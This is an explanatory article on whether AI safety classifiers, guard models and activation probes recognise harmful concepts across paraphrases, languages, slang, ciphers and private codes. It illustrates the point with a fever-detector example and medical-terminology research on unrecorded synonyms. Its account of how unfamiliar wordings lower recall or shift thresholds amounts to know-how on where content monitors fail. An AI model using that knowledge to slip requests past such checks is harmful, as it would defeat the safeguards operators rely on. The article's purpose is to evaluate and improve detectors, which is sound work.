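# Do safety classifiers and probes capture concepts across their many surface forms?

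## What does it mean for a safety classifier to capture a concept?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use these classifiers to block requests for help with things like weapons or cyberattacks. Because a list of forbidden words would be too crude, developers collect examples, have people or other models label them, and train the classifier to match the labels. No collection can include every way of wording a request, so a classifier that does well on its own examples may not do well on new wordings.

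### Guard models, probes and refusals

A guard model is a separate language model used only to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Later guard models followed the design of Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). Its input consists of written guidelines that describe each category of violation, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's replies, the conversation itself, and the required output format. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token also serves as a score between 0 and 1.

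The training data for that model came from Meta's in-house red team, staff who look for weaknesses by attacking the company's systems. They labelled 13,997 prompts with their responses. Only 166 of the prompts fell under guns and illegal weapons, and 89 under suicide and self-harm. The guard model's only other sources of information about weapons requests were the guidelines and the general training of the underlying 7-billion-parameter model. Newer guard models often learn from far more text, much of it machine-written. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a largely synthetic corpus of 1,259,451 records built around a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports that most current guard models have between 1 and 9 billion parameters, which makes them slow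 without specialised hardware.

An activation probe is much smaller. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on those numbers, and in its most common form it computes

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations that represents the text at one chosen layer. Training sets w, a list with one weight for each activation, and b, a single number called the offset. To score a text, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. To get h, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages the activations of a prompt's last eight tokens, which gives between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers depending on the model. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses only the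 last token. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough to fit such a probe (Tsatsos used 450).

Geometrically, the points where the score is zero form a flat boundary through the space of activations. The score measures how far h lies from that boundary and on which side, scaled by the length of w. A new wording changes the score only to the extent that it moves h along w, which can happen even when the meaning stays the same. Coverage of an unfamiliar wording therefore depends on whether the host model represents it much as it represents familiar ones, and whether w picks out the part of the representation that they share.

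The main reason to use probes is that they add almost nothing to the cost of running the host model, which computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier of similar accuracy. Google has deployed probes for cyber misuse in its Gemini models. The probes in the paper are more elaborate than the formula above. They score every token or short window of tokens and then combine the results, since a harmful passage can sit inside a very long prompt.

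Refusal is the model's own trained behaviour of declining requests it treats as harmful. The model takes the whole conversation as input and produces ordinary text, such as an apology and an offer of other help. It doesn't produce a score, so there is no threshold to adjust after training. According to Wang and colleagues, developers usually fine-tune the model on human-labelled examples and then on human rankings of alternative answers, either directly or through a separate reward model. Kramár and colleagues add monitors because they consider current refusal training too easy to circumvent to be sufficient alone.

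### One concept, many surface forms

Suppose a telephone health service wants a detector that picks out written questions about how to bring down a person's fever, so that a nurse can answer them first. The concept is the meaning the detector is supposed to recognise: somebody wants to lower a high body temperature. A surface form is one particular wording, spelling, language or encoding in which that meaning appears. "How do I lower a fever?" is one such form, and there are many others:

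- Paraphrase: "What brings a high temperature down?"
- Missing trigger words: "The thermometer shows 39.5 and she's shivering. What now?" A trigger word is one that is common among the true cases in training, here "fever".
- Misleading trigger words: "Who wrote the songs for Saturday Night Fever?" The word is there and the concept is not.
- Other languages: "Wie senke ich Fieber?"
- Slang and euphemism: "little one's burning up, help".
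- Ciphers: "ybjre n srire", which is "lower a fever" with every letter moved thirteen places along the alphabet.
- Private codes: two parents have agreed that "the kettle is on" means the child has a fever.

The examples in this list get roughly further from the familiar form as it goes on, but the private code is a different kind of case. Anyone who reads German can understand the German question, and anyone who knows the cipher can decode the enciphered one. But nothing in the sentence about the kettle indicates that it means fever. A detector could only learn that from something outside the sentence, such as an earlier message in which the parents agreed on the code.

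Most of these forms are rare, but together they may make up a large share of what people write. Such a collection of rare forms is usually called the long tail.

Researchers have built versions of this example with real data. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 questions from a medical licensing exam and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. They then had a language model rewrite every pair in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and a casual internet post. Across the resulting 4,000 texts, the style varies while the medical claim stays fixed. The probe is for correctness rather than danger, but the design separates concept from surface form as cleanly as any in the safety literature.

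Harm is a harder concept to define. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the correct label as a function of the request's text, the intent behind it, and the context of use, including who is asking and with what authorisation. A request to analyse a malicious program for an authorised investigation shares most of its vocabulary with a request to adapt the program for an attack. Some of what distinguishes the two may never appear in the text, and a detector that receives only text cannot recover it. A fair standard should therefore cover only what the text expresses. By that standard, a detector captures a concept to the extent that it gives the right verdict wherever the text expresses the concept, whatever the surface form, and does not flag text that shares only the vocabulary.

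### Why the examples do not settle the rule

Suppose the health service trains its detector on 2,000 past questions, all written in English and submitted through its own web form. The training procedure looks for a rule that reproduces the labels. "The writer wants to lower someone's temperature" is one such rule. But if nearly every fever question in the collection contains "fever" or "temperature" and no other question does, "the text contains one of these two words" reproduces the labels equally well. "The text is short, mentions a child and begins with *how do I*" might too. The labels show which questions are about fever but not why, so they provide no basis for choosing among rules that agree with all of them. Which rule the training procedure finds depends on what the model already represents and on which rule is easiest to fit, and a rule about words is often easy to fit.

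A test set chosen at random from the same collection as the training data may not show whether a classifier has learned a rule about meaning or a rule about words. Developers hold back some examples for testing, and Inan and colleagues did so by splitting their labelled data at random, with three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. If the two rules give the same answer on every training question, they will also do so on almost every test question, because both sets come from the same web form. Suppose the rules give different answers on one question in a thousand from this source. A test of 500 questions then has a 61 per cent chance (0.999 to the power 500) of containing no such question, and if it contains one, the rules differ in accuracy by a fifth of a percentage point. In use, once people start to write in slang or in German, the same rules might give different answers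 on a third of all questions. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data a classifier receives in use a distribution shift.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested whether probes that detect attacks on language models still work on datasets absent from their training. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts. Several contained only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, such as office emails, so a probe could score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier given the model's internal features identified the right dataset 96.6 per cent of the time. Fomin then compared accuracy on held-back prompts from a dataset used in training with accuracy when that dataset had been left out of training. For the six datasets that allowed the comparison, the gap ranged from 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. In the worst case,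 accuracy fell from 94.5 to 69.1 per cent.

This shows that same-source tests make a detector look better than it is, but it does not identify the rule the probe had learnt. When Fomin removed fourteen features that depended on particular datasets, performance barely changed, presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that those shortcuts cause the gap. Wang and colleagues go further and name trigger words and stock sentence patterns as the alternative rules.

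Examples on which the rival rules disagree reduce the ambiguity, while more examples from the same source leave it in place. XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts, contains many examples of the first kind. It pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so the word "kill" does not predict the label. *HaloGuard 1.0* applies the idea to training by giving each harmful subcategory a harmless counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The same corpus spreads 46 languages across both harmful and harmless prompts, so the language of a text does not predict its label either. Each contrast rules out only the shortcut its designer thought of. Pairs built around the word "kill", for example, do not distinguish a rule about meaning from one that works only in standard English.

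### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Most detectors produce a score and flag a case when the score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose the fever detector has a threshold of 0.60 and the service tries it on 1,000 questions from its web form.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever questions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other questions | 18 | 882 | 900 |

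Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100 (90 per cent). The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases, here questions about something else, that it flags, which is 18 out of 900 (2 per cent). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true, which is 90 out of 108 (83 per cent).

Precision depends heavily on how common true cases are. If the same 100 fever questions arrived among 100,000 messages, with recall and false positive rate unchanged, the detector would flag 90 of them along with 1,998 other messages, and precision would drop to about 4 per cent. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so operators insist on very low false positive rates, and high recall means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

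AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random true case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the example, each of the 100 fever questions can be paired with each of the 900 other questions, giving 90,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share in which the fever question scores higher. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and values below 0.5 mean true cases tend to score lower than harmless ones. Fomin's probe on one model reached 0.997 on held-back prompts from familiar datasets and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training.

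A detector that outputs only a verdict has no AUROC. Counting how often a chatbot refuses harmful and harmless requests gives its recall and false positive rate, but only at a single fixed setting.

### Lost ranking and shifted threshold

Now suppose the health service opens a chat channel for teenagers, who write in slang, and the detector is tested on another 100 fever questions and 900 others from this channel. The fever questions score between 0.30 and 0.65, with only eight above 0.60, and no other question scores above 0.25. Every fever question outranks every other question, so AUROC is a perfect 1. But at the old threshold of 0.60, the detector finds only eight fever questions, so recall falls from 90 per cent to 8 per cent even though the ranking has improved. With the threshold lowered to 0.28, the detector finds all 100 with no false alarms.

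This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that keeps the order, such as subtracting 0.3 from every score, leaves it the same. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) notes that a probe can therefore have a high AUROC while all its scores are too high or too low. If slang adds the same displacement d to the activations h of every text, whatever its topic, a linear probe's score becomes w · (h + d) + b, which equals the old score plus w · d. Because w · d is the same for all slang texts, it can move them across the threshold together without changing their order.

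The classifier fails in the chat channel because the old threshold is in the wrong place, although the scores still separate the fever questions from the rest. A classifier can also fail because its scores no longer rank the cases correctly. If the scores for the fever questions and the rest had been thoroughly mixed, AUROC would be near 0.5, and any threshold low enough to find 90 per cent of the fever questions would also flag about 90 per cent of everything else. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between operating-point failures and ranking failures in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

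A threshold transfers poorly because it is set on one sample of prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set theirs so that a chosen share of harmless calibration prompts, for instance 5 per cent, scores above it. Schwarz sets it so that 95 per cent of a sample of harmful prompts scores above it. Recall falls when harmful prompts in a new wording score lower than those in the sample, and false alarms increase when harmless prompts score higher.

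Real detectors show both failures, often together. On one of the models that Mishra and colleagues tested, the best cut-off for telling correct medical statements from wrong ones was 0.64 in textbook style, 0.97 in patient style, 1.00 in clinical notes and 0.04 in casual posts. They conclude that "the ranking survives a register shift, and the score scale does not". The first half is slightly overstated, because AUROC on that model also fell from 0.81 to between 0.68 and 0.73. Cut-offs chosen on 200 statements per style are noisy, but noise alone is unlikely to explain a swing from 1.00 to 0.04. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34 per cent of toxic prompts from another public benchmark, OR-Bench, depending on the model. AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84, so a better threshold would have recovered only part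 of the loss.

Schwarz's experiment is closer to a true case of lost ranking. Probes for five models separated ordinary harmful and harmless prompts almost perfectly, with AUROC above 0.99. On 70 pairs of harmful and legitimate requests about the same topic, AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At the old thresholds, the probes still caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests, but they also blocked between 69 and 99 per cent of the legitimate ones. When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-block rate was still between 23 and 33 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

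In practice, an operator can correct a shifted threshold by setting a new one for that wording, without changing the detector, but only if they can tell which wording each input uses and have labeled examples of it. Live traffic mixes wordings, so a slang question about fever that scores 0.35 may rank above every other slang question and still fall below a formal question about sunburn that scores 0.40. AUROC over all the traffic can then be poor even if it is perfect within each wording. Someone can collect labeled examples for German or common slang, but nobody has any for a code that two people made up last week.

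## How many names for a concept go unrecorded?

Medical researchers have spent decades listing the surface forms of concepts, because hospital records are hard to search when one doctor writes "kidney failure" and another writes "renal failure". A set of labelled training examples is a similarly incomplete list of surface forms. Researchers have tried to estimate how many forms are missing from the medical lists.

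Entity normalization maps a name in a text to the code of the concept it refers to. The codes often come from the Metathesaurus of the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a resource of the US National Library of Medicine (NLM). The Metathesaurus collects names from many medical vocabularies, such as drug catalogues and disease classifications, and puts all names with the same meaning under one code. Fever has the code C0015967, and a normalization program should return that code for "increased body temperature" too. NLM (2026) reports that the year's first edition contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names, from 195 vocabularies.

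*Discovering Missed Synonymy in a Large Concept-Oriented Metathesaurus* (Hole and Srinivasan, 2000) describes how NLM merges the vocabularies. A program reduces each incoming name to a standard form by ignoring capitals, punctuation, word order and grammatical endings, so that "Deficiencies, Protein" matches "protein deficiency". It provisionally merges names that match, and an expert editor makes the final decision. Names that share no words are harder to match. Every year the editors found synonyms they had missed for about 1 per cent of the concepts already released.

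### What the listed synonyms contribute

In *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy*, Blair, Wang and colleagues (2014) measured how much normalization programs depend on synonyms. They extracted 59,265 disease concepts with 127,431 names from the UMLS and ran four programs on disease names that experts had already mapped to concepts. They then deleted the synonyms, leaving each concept with only its preferred name, and reran the programs. The table gives the share of each program's recall that came from the synonyms.

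| Program | Arizona corpus | NCBI corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean search | 29% | 30% |
| MetaMap, NLM's own tool | 35% | 33% |
| Cosine similarity | 37% | 38% |
| Pairwise learning to rank | 31% | 23% |

The last program learns from training examples which words stand for which concepts, and it still lost about a quarter of its recall. Precision hardly changed in any test, so the synonyms added correct matches without adding many wrong ones. The NCBI corpus is a more thorough annotation of the same 793 abstracts, so the agreement between the two columns is weaker confirmation than it looks. Blair and colleagues counted each distinct pair of name and concept only once, to stop a few common diseases from dominating the result. Their percentages describe distinct names, and the percentages for mentions in running text could be quite different.

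To test whether a much shorter list would work as well, the researchers deleted random fractions of the listed synonyms. If every synonym adds its own match, deleting half of them should remove half of the benefit, or less if some are redundant. The researchers estimated that between 0 and 21 per cent were redundant, depending on the program and the corpus.

Blair and colleagues then went through MetaMap's errors by hand and traced 14 per cent of them on the Arizona corpus, and 34 per cent on the NCBI corpus, to synonyms that the UMLS lacked. All three other programs made about half of these errors too. Ambiguous names caused 26 per cent of MetaMap's errors on the Arizona corpus and 38 per cent on the NCBI corpus. The researchers regard the figures for missing synonyms as a lower bound, because even expert annotators will sometimes fail to recognise a name that a very large terminology does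 not contain.

### Estimating the names nobody recorded

Biologists use the overlap between catches to estimate how many species live in a forest, including those they haven't caught. The same method can estimate how many names a concept has. Suppose two nurses separately list the names they have heard patients use for a fever. One lists ten, the other lists eight, and four names are on both lists. The first nurse therefore has half of the second nurse's names. If the lists are independent and every name is equally likely to be recorded, the first nurse's ten names should also be about half of all the names, which puts the total at about 20. The two lists together hold 14 (10 + 8 − 4), so about six names are on neither list.

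In general, if there are N names and the lists contain a and b of them, the expected overlap m is N × (a/N) × (b/N), or ab/N. Solving for N gives

N = ab / m = 10 × 8 / 4 = 20

Blair and colleagues extend this idea to many lists and many concepts at once. They picture the compiler of a vocabulary as someone who comes across names at random while reading or talking to colleagues. Each name has a rate λ, the average number of times the compiler comes across it, and the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The compiler misses the name entirely with probability e^(−λ), and otherwise it goes into the list. For several independent lists the rates add up:

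P(all lists miss the name) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + ...))

The nurses' lists contain 50 and 40 per cent of the 20 names, which correspond to rates of 0.69 and 0.51. These add up to 1.2, so the probability that a name is missing from both lists is e^(−1.2), or 0.30, which again gives six of the 20 names.

The model also needs an assumption about how many names a concept has. In the simplest version this number follows a geometric distribution: each count is less probable than the count below it by a constant factor q. If p is the probability that at least one list contains a given name, Bayes' theorem gives, for a concept with n recorded names,

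expected number missing = (n + 1) × θ / (1 − θ), where θ = q(1 − p)

With n = 14, p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the result is 5.5, close to the simple estimate. In practice nobody knows p or q, and one concept in one list provides only one number for estimating both. The researchers therefore fitted all the concepts and vocabularies together. The fit also estimates how many concepts are missing altogether, which happens when every list misses all of a concept's names.

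### When the lists are not independent

Real lists are not independent, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Suppose that fever has 40 names, 10 common and 30 rare. The first nurse knows 7 of the common names and 3 of the rare ones, and the second knows 6 and 2. If those names are random picks from each group, the nurses will share 4.2 common names and 0.2 rare names on average, and the formula gives 10 × 8 / 4.4, or about 18, which is less than half the true number. The estimate is too low because the nurses tend to know the same common names, so their lists overlap more than independent lists would. Copying names from one list into another also lowers the estimate.

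Specialisation inflates the estimate. If one nurse records all 10 names that doctors use, the other records all 8 that patients use, and one name is on both lists, there are 17 names and none is missing, but the formula gives 80. Medical vocabularies specialise too. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) searched other vocabularies for 35 concepts absent from SNOMED CT, a very large clinical vocabulary. Every one had some counterpart, mostly in indexes of medical literature and laboratory tests, although only 14 of the counterparts were equal or equivalent in meaning. Missed merges also inflate the estimate, because two vocabularies seem to share no names when the editors have filed their names under separate concepts. This effect may be small, given the 1 per cent a year that Hole and Srinivasan report, but that figure includes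 only the cases the editors found.

To allow for such patterns, Blair and colleagues use a mixture model that sorts concepts into ten classes and the names within each class into four further classes. Each class can have a different rate in each vocabulary, so the model can represent a class that one vocabulary covers well and another omits. For the 40 fever names, treating common and rare names separately gives 7 × 6 / 4.2 = 10 and 3 × 2 / 0.2 = 30, which add up to the correct total.

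This helps, but the model has to infer the classes from the same overlaps they are meant to explain. The estimate for rare names also depends on very little data. With an average overlap of 0.2, most pairs of lists would share no rare name, and names that hardly any compiler finds leave almost no evidence of how many there are. Blair and colleagues note that estimators of this type are systematically too low, so they consider their figure for English a severe underestimate. Their argument is sound for names that are hard for everyone to find, but the estimate could still be too high if the vocabularies specialise in ways the classes don't capture.

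### What the model estimates

The researchers applied the model to diseases, drugs and general English. For English, they used eight printed thesauri and the digital thesaurus WordNet, with more than a million pairs of headwords and near-synonyms.

| | Concepts missing | Synonyms missing | Recorded synonyms per concept | Estimated synonyms per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | about 60% | about 90% | 1.15 | 5.85 |
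| Drugs | 95% | 99% | 0.6 | 3.18 |
| General English | 30% | 93% | about 20 | about 200 |

The percentages for missing synonyms include both unrecorded names for listed concepts and names for unlisted concepts. Only the first kind of gap resembles the situation of a safety classifier, whose developers know which concept they want to detect. Nearly half of the missing disease synonyms belong to diseases that no list contains. If these synonyms are excluded, the published figures imply that the lists lack somewhat more than 80 per cent of the synonyms for the diseases they do contain. Excluding unlisted concepts makes a greater difference for drugs, where the model predicts about 2.5 million substances and the lists have 122,266. If the listed drugs have the average number of synonyms, the lists contain about a fifth of those synonyms, and the figure of 99 per cent mostly reflects missing drugs.

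In English, 86 per cent of the missing pairs belong to headwords that the thesauri already have, but the relation is looser, because near-synonyms can differ noticeably in meaning. Two hundred near-synonyms per word is far more than the number of ways to say the same thing. The data also treat a pair and its reverse as separate entries, as most printed thesauri do, so if a thesaurus lists B under A but not A under B, the unlisted direction can count as missing.

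Blair and colleagues checked the English result by asking people. They picked 300 words from Wikipedia that were not headwords in any of the nine thesauri, such as "phenotype" and "instinctual", and paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to suggest synonyms. Removing misspellings and mismatched parts of speech left 2,871 new pairs. Other workers then judged these pairs, mixed with established synonyms and randomly matched words, without knowing which were new. A statistical model combined the votes and separated the established pairs from the random ones with an AUROC of 0.962. At a strict threshold, which let through fewer than 2 per cent of the random pairs and about 65 per cent of the established ones, 707 new pairs for 214 of the words passed, including "phenotype"/"trait" and "unhealthily"/"badly". The whole collection cost less than $500.

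So missing synonyms exist, and people can find them quickly. But the experiment is a weak test of the 93 per cent figure. The researchers chose words that had no entries in the thesauri, so almost any sensible suggestion was bound to be new. A stronger test would have asked for synonyms of words that did have entries and counted how many the thesauri already listed.

Compiling more thesauri would be a slow way to close the gap. According to the model, it would take about 2,000 independent dictionaries of WordNet's size to find 90 per cent of the undocumented English pairs. If all the missing pairs were equally hard to find, each new dictionary would have about a 1 in 870 chance of containing any particular one, but the easier pairs turn up early and later dictionaries mostly repeat them.

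### Why lists fall behind

The Metathesaurus has grown a great deal and shows no sign of being nearly complete. In January 2000 it had about 1.5 million names for 730,000 concepts, or about two names per concept. NLM's *Statistics* (2025) lists 14.2 million distinct names for 3.45 million concepts, or about four per concept. Some of this growth comes from translations, as 39 per cent of the name entries are not in English. Trivial variants explain little of it, because 13.0 million names remain after NLM reduces them to their standard forms.

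One reason for the growth is that many names are combinations. If a phrase has three parts and each part has four possible wordings, a list needs 64 entries to cover what a rule could express with 12 wordings. *CUILESS2016* examined 5,397 mentions of disorders in clinical text that had no single matching concept. The annotators expressed all but 8 by combining concepts. Qualifiers such as "increased", "moderate" and "severe" also multiply the number of names, and *Mapping Phenotypic Information in Heterogeneous Textual Sources to a Domain-Specific Terminological Resource* notes that the UMLS often leaves them out of its synonym lists.

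Rules for swapping words are risky, though. Hole and Srinivasan looked for pairs of concepts whose names differed only by synonyms, such as "renal failure" and "kidney failure". The editors accepted 9 of the 340 pairs found as true synonyms. Similar spelling is also an unreliable guide. Kate (2021), in *Clinical Term Normalization Using Learned Edit Patterns and Subconcept Matching*, points out that "typical angina" and "atypical angina" are one letter apart and have opposite meanings, while it takes 12 edits to turn "cardiac sarcoidosis" into its synonym "heart sarcoid disease".

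Blair and colleagues also propose a social explanation. Specialists in a small field can use a term precisely, but when other groups start discussing the subject, they bring their own words and stretch the meanings of existing ones. This would explain why Blair and colleagues estimate far more synonyms for ordinary English words than for diseases. They did not test this theory.

### Do the missing names matter in use?

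A list that lacks 90 per cent of a concept's names may still cover most of its mentions if it includes the most common names. Suppose a concept has 100 names and a list contains the 10 most frequent. If a name's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so that the second name is half as common as the first, the list covers 56 per cent of mentions, and a detector that relies on it could miss the other 44 per cent. If frequency is proportional to 1 divided by the square of the rank, the list covers 95 per cent of mentions, and the detector could miss 5 per cent.

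There is good evidence that many listed names are hardly ever used. *Unified Medical Language System term occurrences in clinical notes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2012) searched almost 52 million notes from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, for every UMLS name of reasonable length. Only 3.56 per cent of the names (296,167) occurred, and half of these occurred 18 times or fewer. The total includes names in 21 languages, and the search required exact matches, so the figure understates how much of the English list is in use. Scientific abstracts contain more of the names, though still a minority. NCBO's *Medline Analysis* kept about 13 per cent after a check against 18 million abstracts, and *Finding UMLS Metathesaurus Concepts in MEDLINE* (Rindflesch, Hole and colleagues) found 34 per cent in 11.5 million abstracts with more flexible matching.

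If most of the recorded names are so rare, the unrecorded ones might be even rarer, so a longer list would find little more. *Identifying Urinary Tract Infection–Related Information in Home Care Nursing Notes* reports roughly this result. A list of terms built from nursing notes found signs of infection in 23,418 of 112,237 episodes of care, and adding terms from published abstracts raised this to 24,841, an increase of 6 per cent. But the added terms came from scientists, who are unlikely to use the words missing from a list built from nursing notes.

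Results differ when researchers start from what clinicians write. Kate used 50 hospital discharge summaries in which annotators had marked 6,925 mentions of medical problems, treatments and tests. Every repeat of a name counts as a mention, so common names affect the percentages more than rare ones. Only about 3 per cent of the mentions had no concept in the two vocabularies that the task allowed, SNOMED CT and a list of medications. But looking up the exact name gave the right answer for just 62 per cent of mentions. For roughly a third, the vocabularies contained the concept but the lookup did not return it.

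Many of the names missing from the UMLS were ones that these hospitals used regularly. When Kate added the names that annotators had marked in 50 other summaries from the same collection, accuracy rose to 76 per cent, and an added name can only help if it occurs in both small sets of documents. Part of the gain may come from the annotators' conventions about where a name begins and ends. Ambiguity causes some of the remaining error, because one name can belong to several concepts.

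In *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology*, Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among terms they had selected for being frequent. They collected 2,054 expressions from records at a hospital in Thailand, where doctors write in a mixture of Thai and English. SNOMED CT had a fully matching concept for 85.5 per cent of the expressions but a matching name for only 31.5 per cent. SNOMED CT has no Thai translation, so none of the Thai expressions had a matching name, but even among the English ones only 58 per cent did. Those without one included "f/u" for a follow-up visit and "contact tb" for exposure to tuberculosis. Translation alone does not solve the problem. The researchers cite a study in which the complete Swedish version covered 87 per cent of concepts but only 47 per cent of terms.

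Names collected from one set of records also cover less of the text in others. *Mining of EHR for interface terminology concepts* describes a vocabulary extracted from COVID patients' records. It covered 67.6 per cent of the text it came from but 59.5 per cent of new records, even after the developers had added to it for the new records. SNOMED CT alone covered 46.7 per cent of the new records, so the extra names still improved coverage.

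Blair and colleagues argue that a name's overall frequency is a poor measure of its importance. For normalization, they think it matters more how often people use the name when they mean that concept, and rare names can be the most informative. Overall frequency is an even poorer guide when writers want to avoid detection, because they can choose a name that isn't on the list.

### Lay and social-media language

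The gap is widest where people write informally about their own health. The main source of lay terms in the UMLS is the Consumer Health Vocabulary. More than 70 per cent of its names occurred in the Mayo Clinic notes, compared with under 10 per cent of the names in SNOMED CT, but the vocabulary is small and was last updated in 2011. *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* found that it lacked 34 per cent of the concepts behind the abbreviations in a set of clinical texts.

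Azam, Jiang and Bernard (2026), in *Normalizing Health Concepts with Biomedical Embedding and LLMs*, compared symptom phrases from hospital records with phrases from tweets about COVID. Looking up the exact phrase in a list of 3.6 million English entries gave the right UMLS concept for 67.9 per cent of the 3,144 hospital phrases, but for only 23.5 per cent of the 102 tweet phrases. The tweets included "breathing has become a full-time job", "temp drifted up into the 99s" and the misspelling "breathleness". The list contains little of this range. Both samples count each phrase once, so the figures do not measure how many tweets about fever a lookup would miss.

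A language model can recognise a phrase without having it on a list. Azam and colleagues asked seven models to rewrite each tweet phrase as a standard medical term, then matched those terms to the UMLS, and accuracy rose to between 88 and 98 per cent. The test was easy in one respect, because all 102 phrases referred to either fever or difficulty breathing. Every phrase also had a medical meaning, so the test could not measure the false positive rate. A model that answered "fever" to every mention of temperature, including the weather, would not have scored any lower.

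## Do trained medical systems recognise names they have not seen?

Searching with a list finds only the names on it. A trained system may also recognise names that were missing from its training data, because it can learn what disease names and the sentences around them look like. Researchers can measure how often this works using annotated medical corpora. Every name in these corpora is labelled with the code of its concept, so researchers can check whether the training data contained the name, the concept or neither.

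### Seen names, new names and new concepts

Kim and Kang (2022), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, used these codes to study named entity recognition, the task of marking every disease or drug name in a text. The system has to mark the right words but need not say which disease they refer to. Kim and Kang sorted the names in each test set into three groups:

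- Seen names: the training set contains the name itself.
- New names for known concepts: the training set contains the concept, but only under other names. Finding these takes synonym generalization.
- New concepts: the training set contains neither the name nor the concept.

If the training set labels "fever" and "asthma", then "fever" in the test set is a seen name, "pyrexia" is a new name for a known concept, and "measles" is a new concept.

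The table gives recall on the diseases in BC5CDR, a corpus of 1,500 article abstracts. One dictionary contains only the names in the training set, and the other adds their synonyms from medical databases. BERT is a language model trained on Wikipedia and books, and BioBERT is BERT with further training on biomedical articles. Both then learnt the task from the labelled training set.

| | Share of test names | Dictionary | Dictionary with synonyms | BERT | BioBERT |
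|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen names | 62.3% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 91.5% | 93.3% |
| New names, known concepts | 22.6% | 0% | 32.9% | 64.0% | 74.9% |
| New concepts | 15.1% | 0% | 0% | 63.4% | 73.7% |

BioBERT missed about 7 per cent of the seen names and 25 per cent of the new names for known concepts. The dictionary with synonyms missed two thirds of those new names. So a trained system can recognise most new names for known concepts, but less reliably than names it has seen.

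BioBERT did only slightly better on new names for known concepts than on entirely new concepts, so having seen a disease under another name apparently helped very little. This is probably because the task only requires a system to tell disease names from other words, so it can learn what disease names look like without learning which ones refer to the same disease.

"New" here means absent from the labelled examples. BioBERT had earlier been trained on unlabelled articles that probably contained many of these names, and that training seems to matter most for new names. BioBERT beat BERT by 11 points on new names for known concepts, but by less than 2 points on names that appeared in the labelled examples.

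Some of the misses are also less serious than they sound, because a prediction counts only if it covers exactly the words the annotators marked. A system that marks "encephalopathy" where the annotators marked "acute encephalopathy" gets no credit.

### Why the systems missed new names

COVID-19 provides a cleaner test because the disease appeared after BioBERT's general training. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 sentences containing "COVID-19" and counted a mention as found if the words BioBERT marked included that term. BioBERT found 45.7 per cent of the mentions after training on the NCBI disease corpus and 3.4 per cent after training on BC5CDR. Its overall recall on the corpora's own test sets was 90.5 and 86.3 per cent, respectively.

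The sentences often made clear that COVID-19 was a disease, for instance by mentioning the treatment of patients who had it. To test whether the name itself was the obstacle, the researchers replaced "COVID-19" with "COVID" and changed nothing else. Recall rose from 45.7 to 85.8 per cent for the system trained on the NCBI corpus and from 3.4 to 55.1 per cent for the one trained on BC5CDR. "COVID" was just as new as "COVID-19", but it looks more like an ordinary disease abbreviation.

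The training data explain much of the difference between the two corpora. The NCBI training set contains a disease called "EA-2", which, like "COVID-19", is written as capital letters, a hyphen and a number. When Kim and Kang changed it to "EA" and trained again, recall on "COVID-19" fell from 45.7 to 11.2 per cent. BC5CDR has no disease names of that form, but has chemicals such as "MK-486" and "FLA-63", from which a system could learn that such names are not diseases. Replacing ten abbreviations in the BC5CDR training set with invented ones like "IST-5" raised recall from 3.4 to 27.6 per cent.

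Training on MedMentions, a corpus with several times as many disease mentions, brought recall to only 12.7 per cent. Results for a single term such as COVID-19 can vary a lot. Of four similar models trained on the NCBI corpus, BioBERT was the best and the worst found 13.8 per cent of the mentions. But the experiments with altered names are hard to explain unless the shape of the name matters a great deal.

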